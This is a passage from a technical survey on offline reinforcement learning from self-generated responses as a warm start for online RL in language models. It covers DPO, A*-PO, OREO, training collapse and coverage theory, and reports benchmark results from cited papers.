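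An early version for language models, in *Leftover Lunch* (2023), computes the advantage as the reward minus the frozen reference policy's expected reward. A small network on top of the reference policy predicts this expected reward. Since the reference policy never changes, the network needs training only once.

The weights are always positive, so the model still learns to imitate poor responses to some degree. In the eight-response example, the exponential of the advantage is 5.65 for each correct response and 0.56 for each wrong one, so the six wrong responses together receive 23% of the total weight.

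In *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared exponential weights with signed advantages on human-written solutions. On interview-level problems, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's score rose from 0.06% to 2.15% with exponential weights, 1.87% with supervised fine-tuning and 0.59% with signed advantages. On competition-level problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 1.42% to 2.67% with signed advantages and 2.38% with exponential weights, but fell to 1.38% with supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues suspect that small models need a different reward scale. It may also be that a model that solves almost no problems needs examples to imitate before it can gain from contrasts between better and worse solutions.

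### DPO and falling probabilities

DPO's loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The margin $m$ measures how much training has favored the preferred response over the rejected one. The gradient carries a factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so a pair loses influence once the policy separates it clearly.

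*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that a small DPO step makes a response more likely when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. Under a checker, a correct response always beats a wrong one, but the implied chance never reaches 100%, so training on the pair keeps favoring the correct response, with a steadily weaker effect.

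The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −100, then the preferred response drops to −110 and the rejected one to −130. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than before.

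*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability moves to responses about as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, including responses with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses also drop on test data, and identifies similarity between the two responses as an important cause.

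Correct and wrong solutions to the same math problem are often very similar and may share every line up to an arithmetic slip, so their training updates conflict. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that updates from preferred and rejected responses opposed each other far more on the MATH dataset than on movie reviews or a dataset of chat preferences. On MATH, the gradients from wrong solutions were also consistently larger than those from correct ones. When the two conflict, the gradient from the wrong solution tends to outweigh the other, and steps that both solutions need become less likely. This can defeat the purpose of a warm start, because the online stage has to sample those correct solutions.

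### Policy gradients on old responses

Developers can also run an online method's policy gradient on the fixed dataset:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[w(y)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Setting $w = \rho$ gives importance sampling, which corrects for the data having been sampled from $\pi_0$ instead of the current policy. The correction is exact on average, but $\rho$ is a product of one ratio per token. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, $\rho$ is about 21,000, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few responses then dominate the gradient. The correction also cannot add solutions that $\pi_0$ never generated.

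Practical methods clip the ratios, or drop tokens or whole responses that have drifted too far. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, point out that the first gradient step of a round never triggers GRPO's clipping, and that if this step is too large, clipping cannot pull the policy back.

Setting $w = 1$ avoids the extreme ratios but doesn't limit how far the objective lowers the probability of wrong responses. The model computes probabilities from *logits*, one unnormalized score per token. If a token in a wrong response has probability $q$, the derivative of $\log q$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-q$. This is almost exactly 1 for a token with a probability of one in a million, so the objective keeps lowering that logit at full strength even though the policy has practically stopped generating the token. The same step raises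 every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most, whether or not it is right. This problem is limited on fresh data because the policy rarely generates a response that has become improbable.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* restores that limit by applying a truncated importance ratio to the wrong responses, so their influence fades as they become improbable. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, use a simpler objective with rewards of +1 and −1:

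$$J(\theta) = \sum_i R_i\, \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Raising the probability of the response to the power $1/|y_i|$ gives the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This mean lies between 0 and 1, so the objective cannot diverge. It also appears as a factor in the gradient, so improbable responses contribute less to the gradient.

Oh and colleagues object that the damping comes too late. The arithmetic supports them: halving the geometric mean of a 1,000-token response takes a fall in its total probability by a factor of $2^{1000}$. In their run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy under this objective eventually dropped abruptly. Their alternative, future policy approximation (FPA), weights each response by a forecast of its probability later in training. If $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the logits of the current and original policies, the forecast uses

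$$h_\theta + \lambda\,(h_\theta - h_0)$$

which continues in the direction training has already taken. A wrong response whose probability is falling then loses influence before it has fallen far.

### Estimating the value of a prompt: A\*-PO and OREO

The KL-penalized optimum $\pi^*$ also leads to a regression. Taking logarithms of its formula gives, for every response,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

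The optimal value $V^*$ depends only on samples from $\pi_0$, so developers can estimate it before training starts. Subtracting one response's equation from another's cancels $V^*$, so DPO needs pairs of responses but no value estimate.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents A\*-PO, which estimates $V^*$ from a group of responses and then minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. In the eight-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, the estimate is 0.48. Each correct response should become 2.85 times as likely and each wrong one 0.39 times as likely, which would raise the pass rate from 25% to 71%. The gradient from a response falls to zero when its probability reaches the target, and reverses if the policy overshoots. Wrong responses therefore cannot keep lowering the loss indefinitely,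 as they can in an unweighted policy gradient.

Only the first half of A\*-PO as published is offline. Brantley and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from the starting model to estimate $V^*$, then trained on-policy with one new response per prompt. With A\*-PO, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 76.2% on MATH500 after 11 hours. With GRPO, it scored 73.2% after 20 hours, although the GRPO run compared only two responses per prompt.

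Ritter and colleagues' method, OAPL, applies the regression directly to old responses. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B write eight responses to each coding prompt, dropped the prompts with no successful response, and trained for about 400 updates without resampling. They then generated responses to 4,000 prompts with the improved model and trained for four more epochs. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a GRPO-trained version of the same starting model, using about 200,000 generated responses instead of 650,000. They chose the best of four checkpoints on the test benchmark itself, which inflates the reported accuracy somewhat but doesn't affect the reduction in samples.

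The regression fixes the target only for responses in the dataset, so the rest of the distribution can change freely. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, the estimated value is 0, every target ratio is 1, and the model learns nothing new from the prompt, as with a zero-signal group in GRPO.

OREO, from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, breaks the same equation down by token:

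$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and $r_t$ is zero until the final token. OREO trains a value network alongside the policy to make both sides of the equation match. If a step damages the solution, the predicted value drops, and OREO attributes the error to that step's tokens. In one grade-school math problem, a wrong sum cut the predicted value from 0.82 to 0.39. DPO and A\*-PO attribute errors to the whole response.

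Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 47.5% on MATH before training, 52.5% after OREO, 50.3% after rejection-sampling fine-tuning and 49.2% after DPO. A variant of OREO that treated each response as a whole did worse than the token-level version, which supports the explanation that assigning blame to individual tokens helps. OREO also requires a second network, the value network, and *LLM Post-Training* (2025) notes that training it takes more computation as responses get longer. If the value network's estimate for a step is wrong, the policy learns from that error.

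### What wrong responses contribute

Oh and colleagues trained models with most of these objectives on the same kind of data. Each model's dataset had eight responses to every problem in the MATH training set. The scores below are averages over seven math benchmarks. KTO is related to DPO but doesn't need paired responses.

| Objective | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
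| No training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| KTO | 46.2 | 46.4 | 29.3 |
| A\*-PO, offline version | 44.8 | 46.0 | 29.6 |
| Geometric-mean policy gradient | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| The same with FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, every objective that used wrong responses beat supervised fine-tuning by at least four points. On the other two models, the differences were small except for FPA's, and the order of the older methods varied by model. Two variants of DPO designed for reasoning did worse than plain DPO on Qwen3-4B-Base. None of these runs included an online stage, so the ranking may not hold when offline training is a warm start for online training.

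Wrong responses seem to help most when the test differs from the training data. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on simulated household tasks. In rooms like those in training, rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised the success rate from 62.9% to 79.3%, close to OREO's 80.7%. In new rooms, it raised the rate only from 67.2% to 68.7%, while OREO reached 79.1%.

Online experiments suggest that the choice between correct and wrong responses also affects diversity. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), training on correct responses alone quickly lowered entropy and shortened the responses, while training on wrong ones alone kept entropy high. Using either kind alone harmed reasoning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) nonetheless found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on correct responses was competitive with GRPO.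 They advise against using wrong responses indiscriminately, and their method discards prompts whose responses are all wrong or all correct.

### PCL-Reasoner-V1.5: offline RL without an online stage

Lu and colleagues tested how much a fixed dataset can improve a strong model. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 666,000 math solutions from a teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528. For the offline stage, they selected 6,068 difficult questions for which the teacher's solutions were long, and sampled eight responses to each from the fine-tuned model. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compared the answers with the reference answers. They then removed questions whose responses all received the same score, as well as correct responses longer than 48,000 tokens, which left 14,512 correct and 15,703 wrong responses.

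Training with the geometric-mean objective and no importance weights took 800 updates, or a little over three passes through the data. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on AIME 2024 and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Each test has 30 problems, so the average gain over 32 attempts was about one and a half problems on the first test and less than half a problem on the second. Responses also became 36% longer on the first test and 53% longer on the second. The accuracy gains were concentrated in problems that needed long reasoning, so part of the improvement requires more computation each time someone uses the model.

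Lu and colleagues claim that offline RL saves time and effort compared with online RL. Generation can run on separate machines without waiting for new weights, the software is simpler, and developers can reuse one dataset to try many training settings. These savings are plausible, but Lu and colleagues did not measure them. Their experiment shows that offline RL on self-generated responses can improve a model that is already strong. They ran no online training from the same starting model, so we don't know whether GRPO would have improved it more, or what resources it would have needed. They expect offline RL to be limited by the best responses in its dataset.

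### Collapse in longer runs

Training of PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 stopped after three passes over the dataset. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six coding models for ten passes. They used 8,321 human-submitted programs for 609 programming problems, rather than self-generated responses, and took the recorded test results as rewards. The objective was an unweighted policy gradient with group-normalized advantages, and every group of four programs included at least one correct and one incorrect program.

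The table shows accuracy on MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python problems, at each model's best learning rate.

| Model | Before training | Peak | Epoch of peak | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 4 | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

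The models probably learned less about programming than the largest gains suggest. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0% before training because it wrote text that would not run. Wu and colleagues, using a different setup, measured 36.2% for a Qwen coding model of the same size. The collapses are harder to dismiss, since five of the six models ended far below their peak.

The variance of the log-probabilities that the models gave to the dataset's tokens grew, while the spread of the advantages stayed the same, so the advantages were not the cause. The variance stayed below 0.12 at low learning rates, where the models also learned little, and passed 3,000 in runs that ended at 0%. Anand and colleagues also tracked how much less likely the dataset's tokens were than each model's most likely token. This gap started near zero and then widened, usually faster for incorrect programs than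 for correct ones. The researchers recommend monitoring both measures and stopping training early.

Self-generated responses match the policy exactly at the start of training, which should delay this kind of collapse. But repeated updates still make the wrong responses improbable, which causes the collapse, and Oh and colleagues saw the abrupt drop when training on a model's own samples. Fresh data helped in a small follow-up by Anand and colleagues, who continued training the best checkpoint of the 0.5-billion-parameter model on different submissions to the same problems. In that run, accuracy rose from 42% to 46%.

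## How a warm start changes the signal in online training

An offline run can raise accuracy without being a good warm start. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong responses, and it can reinforce only the solutions that appear in them. A warm start changes how often such groups occur and which solutions they contain.

### How often a group carries signal

For a prompt with pass rate $p$, a group of $G$ independent responses is all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all correct with probability $p^G$. The chance that the group carries signal is therefore

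$$S_G(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) writes the same quantity as pass@G minus the chance that all $G$ responses succeed.

| Pass rate | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 97.2% | >99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.95 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
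| 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

The top rows show why a warm start can help. If a model's pass rate on a prompt rises from 1% to 5%, the share of useful groups of eight rises from about 8% to 34%, so the same amount of generation yields more than four times as many updates. On hard prompts, $S_G$ is close to $Gp$, so raising the pass rate eightfold helps about as much as making groups eight times as large. At a pass rate of 1%, 47% of groups of 64 are useful, close to the 49% of groups of eight that are useful at a pass rate of 8%.

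In the bottom rows, a warm start reduces the signal. When the pass rate on a prompt rises from 50% to 95%, the share of useful (mixed) groups of eight falls from 99% to 34%. The model is better at that prompt, but most of its responses now give online training no signal. *DRIFT* (2026) treats pass rates from 20% to 80% as the dependable range, in which at least 83% of groups of eight are mixed.

The exact balance of correct and wrong responses in a group matters less than whether the group contains both. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a GRPO step on a prompt with $k$ correct responses out of $G$ equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and the wrong responses. For groups of eight, this factor peaks at 0.50 with four correct responses and is 0.33, two thirds of the maximum, with only one.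 *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also finds the largest gradient at a success rate of one half.

The table applies to one prompt at a time. Because $S_G$ is concave, a set of prompts with varied pass rates has fewer mixed groups than the formula gives for their average pass rate. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes an over-trained model whose pass rate fell to 2% at its lowest, and calculates that 85% of its groups of eight had no gradient at that point. The true share was probably higher, because the calculation uses an average pass rate.

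Developers can also choose prompts more carefully, but *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that selection only moves generation to prompts that already have a gradient. Changing the group size doesn't help with hard prompts either. At a pass rate of 1%, 64 responses give about 0.6 mixed groups on average, whether they are split into eight groups of eight or sixteen groups of four. At 50%, eight groups of eight give about 8 mixed groups, while sixteen groups of four give 14.

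Any reduction in the number of samples needed with a warm start comes from training more on each correct response. At a pass rate of $p$, finding one takes $1/p$ samples on average in either stage. An online run usually trains on a correct response once or a few times and then discards it, while an offline run can train on it for several epochs. If this raises the pass rate, all the later online groups benefit.

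### Better coverage and better accuracy can come apart

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how many hard prompts they sometimes solve. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference affects online training. Standard fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of responses the model already produces easily. In each batch, the TailSFT method skips the responses whose loss has fallen most since training began, so the others get more of the training.

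On the coding benchmark MBPP+, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model scored 53.0% after standard fine-tuning and 51.4% after TailSFT, but its pass@16 was higher after TailSFT (78.8% versus 74.7%). Across the math and coding tests, final single-sample accuracy was up to 3.9 points higher when GRPO started from TailSFT checkpoints instead of standard ones. The less accurate checkpoint can therefore be the better warm start. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned on existing datasets, so their result supports the role of coverage but doesn't test self-generated responses.

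Kakkar and colleagues used a warm start on database queries for the same reason. They said that without it, the hardest questions produce only groups in which every response is wrong. They call online RL "substantially more effective" after a warm start. But their warm start raised final pass@16 far more than final accuracy, so much of the added coverage had not turned into accuracy.

Higher reward at the start can also fail to carry over to new tasks. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) compares three starting points for 300 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron agent: the base model, a warm start on an expert's solutions, and a warm start on written critiques. Starting from the expert's solutions gave higher training reward than starting from the base model, but no better results on held-out tasks. Starting from critiques beat both by around 5% on those tasks and matched the base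 model's best result after about 60 steps. The paper suggests that copying the expert taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then amplified. Self-generated solutions to the same tasks might carry a similar risk, although the model already tends to write such solutions.

### Which solutions online training amplifies

The starting policy also affects which solution wins. This is the *inductive bias* of a warm start: online RL strengthens a strategy roughly in proportion to how often the policy already uses it. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, give a formula. If a feature appears in a share $q$ of responses, and responses with it succeed more often than those without it by $\Delta$, the policy-gradient signal in its favor is proportional to

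$$q(1-q)\,\Delta$$

The signal is zero if the policy never samples the feature, however useful it would be.

Suppose a model uses strategy A in 4% of its attempts at a problem and strategy B in 0.1%. A succeeds 60% of the time, B succeeds 90% of the time, and all other attempts fail. In 100 samples, A yields 2.4 successes on average, while B has only a 9% chance of yielding any. About 83% of 100-sample datasets contain a success from A and none from B, and a warm start on one of them reinforces only A.

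Suppose it raises A's share to 50% and lowers the probability of every other response by the same factor. The table shows the effect on GRPO with groups of eight.

| | Before the warm start | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts using A | 4% | 50% |
| Share of attempts using B | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Pass rate | 2.5% | 30% |
| Groups with signal | 18% | 94% |
| $q(1-q)\Delta$ for A | 0.023 | 0.150 |
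| $q(1-q)\Delta$ for B | 0.00088 | 0.00031 |

The warm start achieved its purpose, since five times as many groups now carry signal. But it also increased the push towards A from 26 times to about 480 times the push towards B. Online training will probably settle on A, with a pass rate near 60%, although B could have reached 90%.

Online RL without the warm start also favors A, but less strongly. B disappears because 100 samples are too few to find it, not because of the filter itself. With unlimited samples, B would make up 3.6% of the correct responses, 36 times its original share, while A's share would grow only 24-fold. The developers would need about 3,300 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success with B.

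Online RL can still make a rare strategy more common if it is less rare than strategy B. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, ran online RL in which the model completed solutions from a given opening. On one hard problem, the model initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem in nearly 90% of responses and a theorem named after Dirichlet in fewer than 2%. Training gradually reduced use of the first and increased use of the second. A strategy with a 2% share appears in 15% of groups of eight responses, compared with 0.8% for strategy B, so it has far more chances to earn a reward.

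RL may not strengthen a behavior even if the policy can sample it, because the reward may favor other changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) makes this point about a diagnostic agent that its researchers fine-tuned on deliberately few high-risk cases. The agent performed well overall but poorly on those cases. The paper also warns that online RL may have little to improve if the fine-tuned policy already does well on the reward.

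### What filtering cannot add

With unlimited samples, rejection-sampling fine-tuning aims at $\pi^*$, the original policy $\pi_0$ restricted to its correct responses. On a prompt with pass rate $p$, every correct response becomes $1/p$ times as likely, and every wrong one gets probability zero. The ratio $\pi^*/\pi_0$ is the same for all correct responses, so the KL divergence follows in one line:

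$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_{y:\,r=1} \pi^*(y \mid x)\log\frac{1}{p} = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

This distance is 0.69 for a pass rate of 0.5 and 4.6 for a pass rate of 0.01. A policy with perfect accuracy can therefore be fairly close to the original policy, even on hard prompts. Setlur and colleagues note that if developers stop after $R$ failed attempts at a prompt, the distance grows at most in proportion to $\log R$.

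A warm start also changes what a KL penalty measures. An online run that moved from $\pi_0$ to $\pi^*$ would have a penalty of $\beta\log(1/p)$. If a warm start makes that move first and the resulting model becomes the new reference, the online run's penalty doesn't include that move. The two stages together can therefore move further from the original model than one online run with the same $\beta$.

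Filtered data contains only responses that $\pi_0$ could already sample, and the correct responses keep their relative frequencies. If a prompt has no successes, filtering leaves no training data for it.

The theory in *TailSFT* uses the same $\pi^*$ as its target. Malladi and colleagues study a rule that stops training on a response once its probability has grown by a set factor, and they prove that the rule can be tuned to give coverage at least as good as standard fine-tuning. For self-generated data, the target $\pi^*$ suggests a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the prompt's pass rate. If the pass rate is 0.5, a correct response should at most double in probability, and further training on it takes probability from other correct solutions.

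The analysis so far treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one problem can make the solution to another more likely. Setlur and colleagues show that this effect can be large in online RL. They took two related problems, each with a pass@32 below 1%, and trained the model on the first with the second and its solution in the prompt. Pass@4 rose to 63% on the first problem and to 60% on the second, which the model had only seen as context. With an unrelated problem in the prompt, the result was similar to ordinary RL on the first problem.

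If a warm start lets a model solve hard prompts it had never solved before, the model must have generalized from other prompts, since filtering alone cannot explain the improvement. How much generalization to expect is an empirical question that most theory about coverage does not address.

### How much sampling coverage requires

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) presents coverage as necessary and sufficient for success in both post-training and best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the best. It proves that next-token training tends to improve coverage even though coverage isn't its objective. Both this paper and *TailSFT* measure coverage with the *coverage profile*, the share of a target policy's responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the target is. When the target is $\pi^*$, this share is the fraction of solvable prompts with a pass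 rate of $1/N$ or less, which a developer can estimate from the same samples that go into the offline dataset.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyze an offline stage on self-generated responses, with no checker and no online stage afterward. The model ranks $N$ of its own responses by log-probability, and fine-tuning on the top-ranked one teaches it to write that response directly. They call this *sharpening*. It adds no information to the model, but finding the most likely whole response can be very hard even when computing the probability of a given response is easy. Sharpening does this search during training and stores the result in the weights.

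The cost depends on how rarely the base model samples its own most likely response $y^*(x)$:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If this probability is 0.5 on one prompt and 0.001 on another, the average of its inverse is 501, and almost all of that comes from the second prompt. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and reads its probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. Fine-tuning on the best of $N$ responses nearly matches this limit if the model class can represent the best-of-$N$ distribution. If a checker replaces the model's own ranking, the analogous quantity for one prompt is $1/p$.

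Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study online training. Their measure is the largest ratio between the KL-penalized optimum and the base model:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For one prompt with a right-or-wrong reward, this equals $e^{1/\beta}/(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta})$. At a pass rate of $p=0.01$, it is about 100 for $\beta=0.1$, again matching $1/p$, but only about 7 for $\beta=0.5$. A stronger penalty (larger $\beta$) keeps the optimum closer to the base model, so reaching it takes less exploration.

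Their theorem concerns linear softmax policies, in which training adjusts the log-probabilities through a fixed set of $d$ features. A method that scores far fewer responses than exist must still draw at least on the order of

$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_{\mathrm{cov}}\big\}$$

samples in the worst case. The proof hides one good response among many. A learner either searches through an exponential number of parameter settings or keeps sampling from the base model until the response turns up. Foster and colleagues don't analyze a separate offline stage, but sampling from the base model first and from updated policies later is one of the strategies their bound covers. A warm start therefore cannot avoid the cost in this setting. The construction uses a single prompt, however, so it rules out any help from easier ones.

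Huang and colleagues also show that active exploration can reduce the dependence on coverage. This is compatible with the bound, because their result is about the number of scored responses and the bound is about computation. The exploration method, XPO, adds a bonus that steers the policy towards unfamiliar responses, and it needs few scored responses. Foster and colleagues agree that this is possible without good coverage, but nobody knows how to optimize XPO's objective efficiently, even for linear softmax policies. GRPO has no such bonus, so it depends on coverage for both samples and computation.

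For policy gradients, Setlur and colleagues give a bound that uses the $\log(1/p)$ distance directly. After $T$ updates with $N$ samples each, the gap to the best policy is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a policy that reproduces the collected correct responses, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of value functions the method can fit, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Since the divergence grows only as $\log R$, even responses that took many attempts to find add little to the first term. The bound applies to online training that starts from prefixes of the collected responses, not to fine-tuning on them. The same paper gives a worst case in which ordinary online RL needs a number of samples exponential in the response length.

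Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, argues that poor coverage makes a supervised warm start theoretically necessary for some pipelines. When samples come from a policy that rarely earns a reward, a few of them get nearly all the weight. With strict filtering and a pass rate of 1%, only about 10 of 1,000 samples count. But a warm start on self-generated responses draws from that same policy, so it has the same shortage of successes. Fan's argument is stronger for demonstrations from another source, or for prompts where the developers can sample until they have enough successes.

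### Theory for two stages together

Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, asked whether combining offline data with online exploration beats using one alone. They considered problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions per state and $H$ steps, where the learner has a reference policy $\mu$. The quality of $\mu$ is a number $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy and $\mu$ visit any state and action. Collecting data with $\mu$ and training offline takes on the order of $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method, including any mixture of offline and online learning, can do better in the worst case than

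$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{H^3 S\,\min\{C^*, A\}}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

If $C^*$ is below $A$, offline training alone is optimal. Otherwise, online training that ignores $\mu$ is optimal. This is the most direct theoretical objection to a two-stage pipeline, but it applies poorly to language models. Every partial response is a separate state, so the number of states $S$ is far too large for either method to be feasible without generalization. GRPO also starts from the reference policy, so it can't ignore it. Xie and colleagues also found that a hybrid method can beat both offline and online training when $\mu$ covers the optimal policy only up to a certain step. This case resembles a language model that usually begins a solution well and then goes wrong.

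Other work mixes offline and online data throughout training. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) cites several experiments that predate current language models, in which combining the two outperformed pure offline and pure online RL. In *Hybrid RL*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that their method, Hy-Q, is efficient if the offline data support a good policy and the environment has limited bilinear rank, a measure of complexity. Unlike the usual guarantees for policy gradients, theirs needs no assumption about the coverage of the initial distribution. Hy-Q learns a value function from offline and online data together, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a pipeline that passes only the weights on to GRPO.

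In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare offline and online preference learning as separate methods, without running one after the other. They prove that offline DPO needs *global coverage*, a bound on $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every response. Online RL with a learned reward model needs the bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. DPO's loss doesn't constrain responses outside the dataset, so the policy can shift probability to them. Online training samples from the policy, so it can detect this shift and correct it with the KL penalty. This is a reason to follow a DPO warm start with online training, and to check the model's responses between the two stages.

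The closest match to a warm start is the setting Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They study DPO in rounds, each of which trains on pairs sampled from the latest policy. The first round uses pairs from the initial policy, so it is an offline stage on self-generated responses. If the first batch exceeds a threshold set by the initial policy's coverage $C$, the updated policy has better coverage of the target, and the next batch is more informative. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, while a learner that samples only from the initial policy needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factors multiplying $C$ are 4.6 and 10,000.

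The guarantee doesn't apply below the threshold. This fits the example of strategies A and B, where a warm start on too few samples can lock in whatever those samples happened to contain. Kim and colleagues assume linear softmax policies that can represent the target, and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better response wins only with some probability. The last assumption doesn't hold with a checker, because a correct response always beats a wrong one. They also use the same objective in every round, whereas many pipelines switch from filtered fine-tuning or DPO to GRPO.

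## Tasks on which a self-generated warm start has helped

Several research groups have trained a model on its own responses, continued with online RL, and ended up with a much better model. Only some of them also ran online RL from the original model, skipping the offline stage. That comparison is needed to measure how much the warm start contributed, because online RL alone might have done as well.

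### Software agents

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to fix bugs in Python projects. The model works as an agent, writing some reasoning and one command at each turn, such as one to open a file or run a script. A program executes the command and returns the output. An attempt succeeds if the final code passes the task's tests. Before training, the model solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub.

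The model's main fault was formatting. It often mislabeled the block that should have held its command, or wrote several commands in one turn. The program can't execute such a turn, so the model could diagnose a bug correctly and still make no progress.

For the offline stage, Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks and removed those that were unclear, were very large, or had tests that gave inconsistent results when repeated. The original model attempted each of the remaining 7,249 tasks ten times. About 9% of the attempts succeeded, which left 6,548 for one epoch of fine-tuning. The loss excluded every turn that had triggered a formatting error, but those turns stayed in the context so the model could learn to continue after an error without learning to make one.

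The model wrote all of these attempts, but during data collection its prompt included a worked example of an agent repairing a short script that prints prime numbers. The example showed the correct command format but contained no hints about the actual tasks. Golubev and colleagues removed the example from the prompt for fine-tuning and everything afterwards, so the offline stage also taught the model to work without it.

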